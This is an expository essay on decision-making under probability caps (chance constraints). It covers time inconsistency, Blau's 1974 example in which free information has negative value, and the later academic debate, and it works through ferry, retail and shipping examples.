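# Time inconsistency and negative value of information in decisions under a probability cap

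## Probability caps, plans made in stages, and why free information normally helps

A probability cap is a rule that the probability of a specified bad outcome must not exceed a fixed number. A warehouse manager may want the chance of running out of stock to stay below 5%, while a grid operator may have to keep the chance that electricity demand exceeds generating capacity far lower. Operations researchers usually call such a rule a chance constraint. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set out the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) as a tool for "temporal planning under uncertainty", so the subject included plans that unfold over time from the beginning.

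When decisions come in stages and evidence arrives between them, a decision-maker under a cap can abandon a plan that was best under the same cap one stage earlier, or can prefer not to receive free information. Neither normally happens to someone who maximises expected utility and whose preferences stay the same. The reasons why show fairly precisely which step of that reasoning fails under a cap.

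### Caps and prices

In its simplest form, a capped decision is this problem:

maximise E[benefit], subject to P(bad outcome) ≤ Q

E[benefit] is the expected benefit, the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen, and Q is the cap. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) gives a more general version, in which the planner chooses a decision rule that assigns an action to each thing the planner might observe, and some requirement has to hold with probability at least α (so Q is 1 − α). A planner concerned with several bad outcomes can cap the probability of each one separately or cap the probability that any of them happens, and these are different problems.

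An expected-utility maximiser treats the bad outcome in another way. Such a person attaches a number, a utility, to every outcome and takes the act whose average utility is highest. A disaster simply gets a large negative number. Putting a price on risk is one case of this:

maximise E[benefit] − λ × P(bad outcome)

Here λ is a fixed penalty per unit of probability of the bad outcome, which is equivalent to a loss of λ if that outcome happens.

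Suppose the cap Q is 1% and an engineer has two designs for a machine. The first has a benefit of 10 and a 0.9% chance of disaster, and the second has a benefit of 100 and a 1.1% chance. The cap allows only the first. If the planner instead subtracts λ times the probability of disaster from the benefit, the second wins unless λ is above 45,000, because it adds 90 in benefit and 0.2 percentage points of risk. The cap also gives no reason to prefer a 0.1% risk to a 0.9% one. But it guarantees a limit on risk, whereas under a penalty a large enough benefit can always justify more risk. It also doesn't require the planner to put a number on how bad a disaster would be.

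### What evidence is worth

A ferry operator thinks there is a 10% chance of a storm on tomorrow's crossing. Sailing earns 20 in calm weather and loses 100 in a storm, while cancelling earns nothing. Before deciding, the operator can consult a forecast, which gives a warning before 80% of storms but also before 20% of calm crossings.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a storm after each forecast. Warnings come on 26% of days, 8% with a storm to follow and 18% without, so after a warning the probability is 8/26, or about 31%. After an all-clear it is 2/74, about 2.7%. Weight these two figures by how often they come up and the average is 10% again, exactly where the operator started. That is no accident of the numbers. For any evidence s,

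Σₛ P(s) × P(storm | s) = Σₛ P(storm and s) = P(storm)

so the average of the possible later probabilities always equals the present one. An operator who expected the forecast to raise the probability on balance should have raised it already. Pozzi, Malings and Minca, in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (2020), describe a measurement as a trade, in which the decision-maker gives up the present belief for a random draw from the possible later ones, with the same mean.

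The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, rather than deciding without it. It is negative if learning makes the decision-maker worse off by their own rule. With no forecast, the operator should sail, for an expected 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. With an infallible forecast, the operator would sail on exactly the calm days, for an expected 18, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 10. With the real forecast, the best plan is to sail after an all-clear and cancel after a warning, for an expected 0.72 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 = 12.4. The expected value of sample information (EVSI), meaning imperfect evidence, is 4.4. Charnes and colleagues recommend "clairvoyant" decision rules, which may depend on things nobody could yet have observed, for judging what information could be worth in principle.

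Could the value be negative? Not for an expected-utility maximiser who gets the evidence free. Write u(a, h) for the utility of act a if h is the truth, and P(h, s) for the probability that h is true and the signal comes out as s. Deciding without looking is worth

maxₐ Σₛ Σₕ P(h, s) u(a, h)

and looking first is worth

Σₛ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, s) u(a, h)

The first expression requires the same act after every signal, while the second lets the act vary with the signal. Because the second still allows the same act every time, the best plan it allows is at least as good as the best single act. It is strictly better unless some single act is best, or tied for best, after every signal.

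Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* offers an analogy. A government that wants to maximise total income can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. Choosing state by state yields at least as much income in every state, and so at least as much in total.

The result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a 1967 note. Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability that takes more evidence into account, if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument further back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

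The argument also has a geometric version, which Pozzi and colleagues give in terms of losses. On a graph of the operator's expected earnings against the probability of a storm, p, sailing is the straight line 20 − 120p and cancelling is a flat line at zero. The operator's best expected earnings at each p follow the higher of the two lines, forming a curve that bends only upward, at the kink where the lines cross. The average of points on such a curve cannot lie below the curve at their average probability. Since the probabilities after the forecast average to the present one, the forecast cannot lower expected earnings.

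The proof needs several assumptions. The information must be free in time and missed opportunities as well as money, and looking must not change the events on which success depends. The decision-maker must update by Bayes' rule and, as Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information*, must be certain of doing so. The signals must also divide the possibilities into groups that do not overlap. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand can stop at any of 60 positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three positions left open are even, and vice versa. Suppose the observer can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that returns a dollar if it wins. After looking, the observer will always buy the losing bet. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that it is disputed whether anyone's evidence really works like this.

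The theorem also concerns only expectations. On 2% of days the ferry will sail into a storm after an all-clear, and the operator will then wish the forecast had been different.

### Plans that come apart

The ferry needs only one decision. With several in a row, the standard tool is dynamic programming, and its foundation is a principle that Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called the principle of optimality. A policy is a sequence of decisions, and an optimal policy is the most advantageous one by some criterion the planner has fixed beforehand. Whatever the first state and the first decisions, Bellman wrote, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state in which those first decisions leave the planner. This spares the planner from comparing every possible sequence. It is enough to work backwards using an equation, which Chong, Miller and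 Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, write in essentially this form:

V(x) = maxₐ { r(x, a) + E[V(next state)] }

V(x) is the best expected total from state x onwards, and r(x, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a there.

The principle holds for someone who adds up expected rewards because the total is a weighted sum over the branches the future might take, and what the planner does on one branch doesn't affect the others. If the plan were second-best on a branch the planner might reach, replacing that part would raise the total, so the plan would not have been best. The same is true with a penalty for risk, which only adds another term to the sum. Chong and colleagues cite a remark by the operations researcher Eric Denardo that the word "principle" is misleading, because it suggests a fundamental truth when the result follows from simpler facts.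 The principle may fail when those facts don't hold.

Time inconsistency occurs when a plan that is best at the start stops being best, by the same rule, at a stage the plan itself leads to, though nothing unforeseen has happened. A ferry operator who cancels after a warning, as planned, is not being inconsistent. Alexander Shapiro's definition of time consistency, which Chong and colleagues quote, requires that the best decision now not depend on scenarios the planner already knows cannot happen.

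Strotz's classic study of saving, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each date by how far off it is. As a date draws nearer, its weight changes, and the person departs from the plan even if tastes and means turn out as expected. Only discounting at a constant rate avoids this. A person who doesn't foresee the problem becomes, in Strotz's word, a "spendthrift", but one who does can precommit by removing their own later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs and his own choice to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The alternative is "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those the person will actually follow.

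Later writers sorted these responses into the three kinds of planner in use today. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews their history. A naive planner does not foresee their own reversals. A sophisticated planner foresees them and plans around them, as in Strotz's consistent planning. A resolute planner adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it, even where it later requires a choice they would rather not make. Edward McClennen worked out the idea of resolute planning in 1990.

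Peter Hammond's example from 1976 shows how the three kinds of planner differ. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and least wants to be an addict. Once they have started, they will prefer to go on. The naive planner starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated planner never starts, and the resolute planner starts and then stops on schedule. Resoluteness gets the best result here, if people can manage it. Some apparently can. In an experiment that John Hey and Gianna Lotito report in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

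Strotz's saver and Hammond's addict reverse their plans because their preferences change. A planner under a probability cap can reverse a plan even if their preferences stay the same, because the cap violates the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Roughly, this axiom requires that a choice on one branch of a plan not depend on what lies on another.

### Two readings of one cap

How it breaks depends on what the cap means once evidence is due to arrive. Write π(s) for the action that the plan π prescribes after evidence s. The whole-plan cap applies once, at the start, to the total probability averaged over everything the planner might learn:

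Σₛ P(s) × P(bad outcome | s, π(s)) ≤ Q

The updated cap applies the same number afresh to the current probability after each piece of evidence:

P(bad outcome | s, π(s)) ≤ Q for every s

Charnes and colleagues list both, calling them "total" and "conditional" probability constraints, and leave the choice to the modeler. The year before, in *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming* (1971), Eisner, Kaplan and Soden had asked how earlier decisions and chance events should affect the constraints on later periods.

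The updated cap is the stricter of the two. If every figure in an average is at most Q, so is the average, but an average can be at most Q even when some of its figures are higher. Suppose the bad outcome is a ferry caught in a storm, Q is 2.5%, and 74% of mornings bring an all-clear. The plan to sail only after an all-clear has a 2% overall chance of the bad outcome, so it satisfies the whole-plan cap. On a morning with an all-clear, however, the current probability is 2.7%, so the updated cap keeps the ferry in port. The whole-plan cap allows a risk of up to 2.5%/0.74, about 3.4%, on such a morning, because the ferry runs no risk on mornings with a warning. This is the remaining risk budget, the part of a cap still available after the planner subtracts risk already run or reserved for other branches.

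When the cap applies to the whole plan, the danger is that the operator will abandon the plan partway through. An operator who gets the all-clear and compares that morning's 2.7% with the original 2.5% will cancel, even though the best plan the day before was to sail if this forecast came.

With the updated cap, the danger is that the planner will refuse free information. The proof that such information helps assumes that the planner can ignore the signal. But an act whose risk is within Q before the planner looks may exceed Q after bad news, so the cap may no longer permit ignoring the signal. The planner can then do better by not looking, as Roger Blau showed with an example in 1974.

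## 1959 to 1974: chance-constrained programming and Blau's example

### Heating oil

The method Blau examined grew out of a scheduling problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company had to decide how much heating oil to make and where to store it before knowing how cold the winter would be. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, list complications including uncertain weather and demand, production spread over several refineries, limited storage, and required minimum supplies.

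Charnes and colleagues recalled in their 1972 survey that the researchers first treated the problem as a game against nature, where the planner looks for the plan that works best in the worst weather the game allows. This amounts to planning against an opponent who knows the plan and wants it to fail, and the researchers thought such "clairvoyant malevolence" described winter weather poorly.

The company's policy was also awkward to model. As the major supplier of a product of national importance, it aimed to meet all demand. But some winters could bring more demand than it could supply, and the researchers found that this had already happened several times. Each time, extraordinary measures outside the company's control had been needed to relieve the crisis. A requirement to meet demand in every possible winter would therefore have had no solution. The researchers wanted "a rule which was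 to hold almost all, but not all, the time", and a probability cap is such a rule.

Another option would have been to put a price on shortages. That would have required estimating what it costs when a city runs out of heating oil in January. A company can look up the cost of storing a barrel, but it has no comparable figure for cold houses and emergency deliveries, and other people bear most of that cost.

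Byrne, Charnes and colleagues (1967) also made a more general case for constraints in *Some New Approaches to Risk*, a report on investment. They wrote that the usual approach was to reduce each option to one number, such as a utility or a present value with an adjusted discount rate, which meant deciding at the outset how to trade risk against return. They preferred to keep the probability distributions in view and to handle some aspects of risk through constraints. In one of their examples, a company can launch a product nationally, with a 30% chance of losing 1, a 20% chance of breaking even and a 50% chance of gaining 5. The launch earns 2.2 on average. A company that caps the chance of a loss at 25% would reject it, even if the possible gain were 500. Byrne and colleagues say the two approaches differ only in emphasis, which seems to understate the difference in a case like this.

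The company in this example could also try the product in one region and go national only if regional demand was large. So plans to wait for evidence were part of the subject well before anyone asked about the value of that evidence.

### From probabilities to ordinary inequalities

In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper turned the heating-oil work into a general method for finding decision rules. For example, a refinery's rule might be to produce a fixed amount each month plus some fraction of the previous month's demand. Charnes and Cooper first worked out which probability distributions would be best, then looked among rules of a prescribed form for the ones that came closest to producing them.

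Part of the method's appeal was that the probabilities could often be made to disappear. Suppose that demand for oil follows a normal bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that the chance of a shortage may not exceed 5%. Then

P(demand > stock) ≤ 0.05 holds exactly when stock ≥ 100 + 1.645 × 20 ≈ 133

The number on the right is the 95% fractile of demand, the level that demand stays below 95% of the time. This step replaces the chance constraint with an ordinary inequality. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, proved that such replacements exist for a general class of linear decision rules. Their proof covers maximizing expected value (the "E-model"), minimizing variance (the "V-model") and maximizing the chance of reaching a target (the "P-model").

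A forecast changes the distribution of demand and therefore the fractile, so under an updated cap the required stock changes with every forecast. A whole-plan cap does not require this, because the planner can hold less stock after one forecast and make up for it by holding more after another.

### Plans that run out of options

Researchers were already treating these two readings as separate models in the 1960s. In *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Kirby (1967) studied one model with total probability constraints and another with conditional ones. They showed that in both models the best piecewise linear rule is also the best rule of any kind. Given this result, the choice between the two models seemed to matter little.

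*Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming*, by Mark Eisner, Robert Kaplan and John Soden, deals mainly with the more basic question of which rules satisfy the constraints at all, and only briefly with how to pick the best of them. The three called the whole-plan cap a "total probability constraint" and the updated cap the "conditional-go approach". In a chapter of *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis* (Lorenz 2011), Lorenz, Matthias Schmidt, Hermann Held and Elmar Kriegler credit them with being the first to notice that the conditional-go approach can leave a planner with no permissible plan.

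Suppose that in 3% of winters demand is more than Standard Oil could meet whatever it did, and that the cap on the probability of a shortage is 5%. In summer, with no forecast, the company can satisfy the cap by preparing well for the other 97%. If a reliable forecast then predicts a winter in which demand can't be met, every plan has a chance of shortage near 100%, so none satisfies the cap under the updated probabilities. Less reliable evidence has the same effect if it raises the probability of such a winter above 5%.

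This result is a little awkward, since the researchers had adopted a probability cap because the company could not meet every possible demand. The same fact makes the updated cap impossible to satisfy once the company foresees such a winter. With perfect information, the problem is general. Lorenz et al. point out that if nobody can rule out the bad outcome beforehand, then with some probability the planner will learn that it is unavoidable. The cap then cannot guide the choice, because only plans that comply are ranked by cost, and there are none. Ranking the non-compliant plans by cost would be worse, as it would favour doing nothing.

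Eisner, Kaplan and Soden also had an approach that avoids such dead ends. Gochet (1975), in *A Note on the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming with Random b-Vector*, describes it as "safety-first". At each stage, the planner may take only decisions that leave a feasible decision at every later stage. An oil company that followed this approach would have to build enough tanks in summer to satisfy the cap after the worst forecast it might receive, however improbable that forecast is. This brings back some of the pessimism of the game against nature. And if no number of tanks would be enough, the company has no permissible decision in summer either.

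### Blau's ordering

An updated cap that the planner can always satisfy has a different problem. Roger Blau, of the University of North Carolina, applied ordinary decision analysis to the basic chance-constrained version of a linear programme, a problem in which costs and constraints are all linear. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gives an example in which

0 > EVSI > EVPI

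The planner is worse off with imperfect evidence and even worse off with perfect evidence. Blau called this an "apparent dilemma" and suggested a resolution. Charnes and Cooper criticised the argument in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975).

For an expected-utility maximiser such as the ferry operator, the order is reversed, with EVPI at least as large as EVSI and EVSI at least zero. An operator who knows what the weather will be can always imitate one who has only a forecast, by randomly generating "warnings" at the same rates as the real forecast and acting on those. Knowing the truth therefore cannot be worse than having the forecast. An updated cap can forbid this imitation, just as it can forbid ignoring a forecast.

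### A shop with two kinds of day

A small problem reproduces Blau's ordering. A retailer sells a product that spoils overnight. On 90% of days customers want 1 unit, and on 10% of days they want 10. Stock costs 1 per unit, and the retailer wants to spend as little as possible while keeping the chance of a shortage to at most 10%.

Without information, the retailer orders 1 unit every day. The chance of a shortage is then exactly 10%, which the cap allows, and the cost is 1.

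Now suppose the retailer learns each day's demand before ordering, and applies an updated cap. On a day with demand of 1, the retailer orders 1. On a day with demand of 10, any order below 10 makes a shortage certain, so the retailer must order 10. The expected cost is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

so the EVPI is 1 − 1.9 = −0.9.

Next, replace this with a forecast that catches half of the high-demand days and never raises a false alarm. An alarm comes on 5% of days, and the retailer then knows that demand will be 10 and orders 10. On the other 95% of days, the probability of high demand is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. That is within the cap, so the retailer orders 1. The expected cost is

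0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45

and the EVSI is −0.45. This is Blau's ordering, 0 > −0.45 > −0.9.

It would be natural to conclude that the damage grows with the quality of the information, but it doesn't. Take a forecast that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of day. It raises an alarm on 26% of days, of which 8 percentage points are real and 18 are false. After an alarm, the probability of high demand is 0.08/0.26, about 31%, so the retailer has to order 10. With no alarm it is about 2.7%, and 1 unit is enough. The expected cost is

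0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × 1 = 3.34

and the EVSI is −2.34, much worse than the −0.9 for perfect information. Perfect information at least tells the retailer which days need ten units, whereas this forecast makes the retailer buy ten on many days when customers want one.

All three results follow from one formula. Each time the evidence lifts the probability of high demand above 10%, the retailer has to buy 9 extra units, so the value of information is

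−9 × P(the evidence lifts the probability of high demand above 10%)

Nearly worthless evidence can therefore do the most harm. Suppose the retailer hears on one day in a hundred that demand will definitely be 1, and hears nothing on the other ninety-nine. Hearing nothing raises the probability of high demand from 10% to 0.1/0.99, or about 10.1%. The retailer must order 10 units on those days, so the expected cost over all days is 9.91.

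This last result depends on the probability of high demand starting exactly at the limit. If 8% of days had high demand, hearing nothing would raise the probability to only about 8.1%, and the retailer could keep ordering 1. But perfect information would still have negative value, because it would raise the expected cost from 1 to 1.72.

### When an updated cap rewards learning

Information can also lower the expected cost under an updated cap. If 20% of days had high demand, the retailer would have to order 10 units every day without information, at a cost of 10. With perfect information, the expected cost would fall to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Information helps here because the 20% chance of high demand exceeds the cap, so the retailer can order less only after learning that demand will be low.

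The oil company with bell-curve demand also gains from a forecast. Suppose the forecast reduces the standard deviation of demand from 20 to 10, whatever level of demand it predicts. The company then needs a stock equal to the new average plus 1.645 × 10. The new averages themselves average 100, so the company holds about 116 on average instead of 133. A planner with demand of this kind could use an updated cap for years without encountering Blau's problem.

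Under an updated cap, the retailer and the oil company both buy the fractile that the current evidence implies. The two cases differ because the average of those later fractiles can be higher or lower than the original one. In the shop, the 90% fractile of demand jumps from 1 to 10 as soon as the probability of high demand passes 10%, and bad news adds far more to the cost than good news saves. Lorenz and coauthors show that, in general, learning cannot raise expected cost if the plan that is best without information stays permissible whatever the planner learns.

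The retailer who learns the truth spends 0.9 more and never runs short, while the uninformed retailer runs short on one day in ten. Most people would say that avoiding these shortages is worth something, but the negative value of information does not include that benefit, because the uninformed retailer already satisfied the cap. A retailer who would pay more than 9 to prevent a shortage is better off with perfect information, even under the updated cap. Without a figure for what a shortage costs, the retailer cannot tell whether the extra spending was worthwhile.

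### The same shop under a whole-plan cap

With a whole-plan cap, the retailer may run short on 10% of days overall and can choose which days those are. Given perfect information, the cheapest plan is to order 1 unit when demand is 1 and nothing when demand is 10. The total chance of a shortage is exactly 10%, and the expected cost is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Perfect information is now worth +0.1. With the forecast that catches half of the high-demand days, the retailer orders nothing after an alarm and 1 unit otherwise. The retailer is again short on 10% of days, half of them after alarms and half on the high-demand days that the forecast missed, and the cost is 0.95. The forecast that is right 80% of the time is no use under this cap. Ordering nothing after each of its alarms would leave the retailer short on at least 26% of days, and ordering 10 would cost too much. The retailer can ignore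 it and keep ordering 1, so the forecast does no harm.

| Evidence before ordering | Cost, updated cap | Chance of shortage, updated cap | Cost, whole-plan cap | Chance of shortage, whole-plan cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Catches half of high-demand days, no false alarms | 1.45 | 5% | 0.95 | 10% |
| Right 80% of the time | 3.34 | 2% | 1 | 10% |
| Perfect | 1.9 | 0% | 0.9 | 10% |

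The usual ordering is back, but the plan is strange, because the retailer leaves the shelf empty on the days when it knows that ten customers are coming. The retailer is allowed some shortages, and it saves the most by using them where a shortage is most expensive to prevent. If the shop is going to run short anyway, stocking even one unit wastes money.

The result is strange partly because the probability cap counts a shortage of one unit the same as a shortage of ten. The informed retailer leaves an average of 1 unit of demand unmet per day, compared with 0.9 for the uninformed one, so customers are slightly worse off when the retailer has better information. A cap on the average number of units short would remove the incentive to concentrate shortages on the busiest days, because each unit left unordered would save the same amount of money and use the same amount of the allowance.

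A limit on the overall rate of failure can be sensible. A shop that has promised to be fully stocked on nine days out of ten keeps its promise under this plan as cheaply as possible. The plan is much harder to defend when the decision comes only once and failure is serious. Lorenz and colleagues, who had found the same pattern in targets for limiting global warming, call it a "questionable recommendation" to give up on protection after bad news only because the risk would have been zero after different news. Giving up for that reason violates what decision theorists call consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on present and future outcomes, not on what would have happened if the news had been different. An updated cap respects that principle, which is much of its appeal, but this is also why the retailer can't use the quiet days to offset the risk on busy ones and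 has to buy ten units when it is busy.

A retailer may well not follow the instruction to leave the shelf empty. A naive retailer adopts the whole-plan cap and expects to spend 0.9. When a busy day arrives, however, the retailer sees that an empty shelf makes a shortage certain, applies the 10% limit afresh and orders ten units. This retailer spends 1.9 on average, as if the updated cap had applied from the start. A resolute retailer keeps to the plan and spends 0.9. A sophisticated retailer foresees that learning the day's demand would raise the average cost to 1.9, and so prefers not to learn it and spends 1.

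## 1975 to 1988: the dispute over Blau's example and what settled it

Blau's example started an argument that ran for more than a decade, mostly as short notes in the journal *Management Science*. In their 1975 comment, Charnes and Cooper objected that the wider questions Blau raised about Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics were "only adumbrated rather than developed in detail".

They also referred to "what he calls" the basic chance-constrained model. It is fair to object that one model can't represent the whole method, because chance-constrained programming lets the planner choose which probabilities to cap. A retailer whose cap applies to the whole plan, for example, is never worse off for getting a forecast. Blau's example is at most a reason to avoid caps that the planner reapplies after each piece of evidence.

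### Same orders, different accounts

The critics made a broader case in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (Hogan, Morris and Thompson, 1981), which compared the method to stochastic programming with recourse. In a recourse model, the planner decides, sees what happens and then pays to correct any shortage, for example with an emergency delivery. The model therefore includes the cost of a shortage instead of capping its probability.

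Hogan and colleagues built on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence. Roughly, a capped model and a recourse model can produce the same decisions but assign them different values.

The shop with two kinds of day shows how large the disagreement can be. High demand comes on 10% of days, and the retailer may run short with a probability of at most 10%. A second retailer might have no cap but count each shortage as a loss of 90. Ordering 10 units instead of 1 costs an extra 9, which is worthwhile when the probability of high demand exceeds 9/90, or 10%. The two retailers therefore place the same order after any evidence. Perfect information would reduce the second retailer's expected loss from 1 + 0.1 × 90 = 10 to 1.9.

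| Evidence before ordering | Value under the updated cap | Value if each shortage costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out high demand on one day in a hundred | −8.91 | 0.09 |
| Catches half of high-demand days, no false alarms | −0.45 | 4.05 |
| Right 80% of the time | −2.34 | 4.86 |
| Perfect | −0.9 | 8.1 |

Both retailers buy the same stock and run short on the same days. The two columns differ only because the second retailer's accounts include the shortages that the evidence prevents.

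In this example, the cap produced the same orders as a price on shortages, which gives some support to defenders of caps. The only error was in the calculated value of the forecast, which had the wrong sign, but a manager needs that value to decide whether to pay for the forecast.

Hogan and colleagues also examined published applications and found little evidence that people used the method with the necessary care. They concluded that the method was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and of limited value for computation. In *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983), Charnes and Cooper answered that the critics had contrived a "very simple artificial example" to indict the whole method, and had analysed it wrongly. Hogan and colleagues replied again in 1984.

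### Can a utility function stand in for a cap?

The two retailers agree only because of the shop's prices. If the supplier doubled its price, avoiding a shortage would cost 18, and the retailer who counts a shortage as a loss of 90 would order more only if high demand was over 20% likely. The capped retailer would still order more whenever that probability was above 10%. No single loss assigned to a shortage reproduces the cap in every situation.

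This is a problem for the most constructive attempt to remove the dilemma, Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985). The paper considers a planner who doesn't know the exact distribution of a quantity such as demand but can observe a random sample before deciding. Jagannathan derived the value of the sample for recourse models, then obtained similar results for chance-constrained models, with no anomalous values of information, by using a utility function that depends on both the cost and the probability of violating each constraint.

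Irving LaValle, a decision theorist at Tulane University, objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) that Jagannathan had changed the problem. A planner who trades cost against risk is not under a cap, so LaValle concluded that the absence of negative information value in the new problem did not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan thought LaValle was also claiming that the utility function had to be linear in the probability of violation, so that each percentage point of risk counts the same. Jagannathan's *Response*, in the same issue of the journal, gave a counterexample and said that LaValle had relied on a misstated result.

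A numerical example shows why linearity matters. Suppose the retailer has no cap but adds a penalty of 50p² to the cost, where p is the current probability of a shortage. Without information, the retailer orders 1 unit and the total is 1 + 50 × 0.1² = 1.5. With perfect information, the retailer does best to order 10 on busy days, and the total is 1.9, so the information is worth −0.4. The retailer can't avoid this loss by ignoring the information and always ordering 1, because the average penalty would then rise from 0.5 to 0.1 × 50 = 5. With a linear penalty, ignoring the information would leave the average penalty unchanged, because the probabilities after the information arrives average to the probability before it.

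A linear penalty is sufficient but not necessary. A penalty that rose more and more slowly with p would also let the retailer get the information without being worse off, so Jagannathan may have been right about the general claim. But this doesn't apply to the cap, which amounts to a penalty of zero up to 10% and an unlimited one above it, an extreme case of the kind of curve that can make information harmful.

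Robert Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), the third note on the subject in that issue, re-examined whether capped problems and utility-maximising ones are equivalent. It used Jagannathan's own numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to "explain" the value of information within chance-constrained programming. Jagannathan's trade-off has nevertheless lasted better than the attempt to equate it with a cap, and climate economists later revived the trade-off as cost-risk analysis.

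LaValle had already dealt with the underlying question a year earlier. LaValle (1986), in *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs*, compared the best results available to a capped planner under different assumptions about what the planner learns. Lorenz and colleagues regard this as the rigorous analysis that confirmed Blau's problem. They also credit LaValle with showing that it doesn't arise under an "ex ante constraint", which is LaValle's term for a whole-plan cap. A planner who takes act a whatever the signal s has a total risk of

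Σₛ P(s) × P(bad outcome | s, a) = P(bad outcome | a)

This is the same risk as without the signal, so any act that met the whole-plan cap before still meets it. The signal can only add to the plans available.

### A preference that flips

LaValle identified the formulation at fault. The fault arises because a probability cap violates the independence axiom, which requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

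Suppose a shipping company will send a cargo to a northern port or a southern one, with equal probability, and has a 10% cap on the chance of late delivery. It can ship north by standard service, which costs 1 and has an 8% chance of being late, or by express, which costs 2 and has a 2% chance. Only one service goes south, and it has a 15% chance of being late.

If the company knows that the cargo is going north, both services satisfy the cap and it chooses standard, which is cheaper. If it has to book before it knows the destination, the risks are

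standard: ½ × 8% + ½ × 15% = 11.5%

express: ½ × 2% + ½ × 15% = 8.5%

Only the express option now satisfies the cap, so the company chooses it. Adding the same southern service to both gambles has reversed the company's preference.

A price on risk could not do this. If the company charged itself λ per unit of probability, it would choose standard for a known northern trip whenever 0.06λ < 1. With the destination unknown, the differences in risk and cost would both be halved, giving the equivalent condition 0.03λ < 0.5. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the violation to the fact that a cap cannot be split into separate limits for each state of the world, because avoiding the bad outcome in one state affects how far the planner must avoid it in others.

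Blau's ordering comes from the same kind of reversal. A retailer who knows that the day will be busy prefers ordering 10 units to ordering 1. But when there is a 90% chance of a quiet day, on which 1 unit is enough, the retailer prefers ordering 1 every day to ordering 10 on busy days and 1 on quiet days, because ordering 1 every day satisfies the cap and costs less.

### Wakker's argument

Peter Wakker, then at the University of Nijmegen, generalized the connection in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988). He argued that anyone who violates independence will face some situation in which they would rather not have free information. Refusing it is fully rational by their own standards and need not come from fear of the truth or dislike of responsibility.

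The argument adds one earlier choice to the shipping company's problem. On Monday, the company decides whether to hear the destination before it books.

1. If it listens and hears "north", it will choose standard, because it prefers standard at that point. If it hears "south", it has nothing to choose.
2. Seen from Monday, listening is therefore the same as choosing the gamble with standard service, which has an 11.5% chance of being late.
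3. If it doesn't listen, it will book express for the northern port, and the chance is 8.5%.
4. On Monday the company prefers the second gamble, so it refuses to hear the destination.

The harm here differs from that in Blau's example. With perfect information, the retailer spends more, while the shipping company spends less and takes more risk than Monday's cap allows. In both cases, the planner judges the whole plan by the cap at the start and expects to apply the same cap afresh later.

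In Lorenz and colleagues' summary of the theorem, information can make a decision-maker worse off if they violate independence, correctly foresee their later choices and, as a consequentialist, ignore foregone branches when making those choices. Wakker therefore proposed willingness to receive free information as a test that only expected-utility maximisers always pass.

Referees objected that the argument assumes its own conclusion. It would be circular if it assumed that people agree in advance with their later choices, since that assumption is more or less equivalent to independence. Wakker replied that it does not assume this. The company only has to foresee on Monday that it will book standard service later and have no way to prevent it, even if it does not approve of that choice in advance.

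The information must also change nothing except beliefs about the facts it concerns. Wakker conceded that this makes the argument look circular in another way, because a defender can explain away any counterexample by saying that the information changed something else. The economist David Kelsey raised a difficult case in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"* (1989). Someone might refuse a test for a gene that causes death at around 40 because they don't want to live with the knowledge until then. Wakker answered that if the result affected no future action or utility, the person should be indifferent to taking the test.

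In the same commentaries, the philosopher Sobel pointed out that whether a violator of independence would refuse information depends on what the information is about. If a separate coin toss decided the destination for each type of booking, a company that heard both results could pick a booking that was going north, so it might well want to hear them. Wakker agreed that the theorem shows only that there is some information a violator would refuse.

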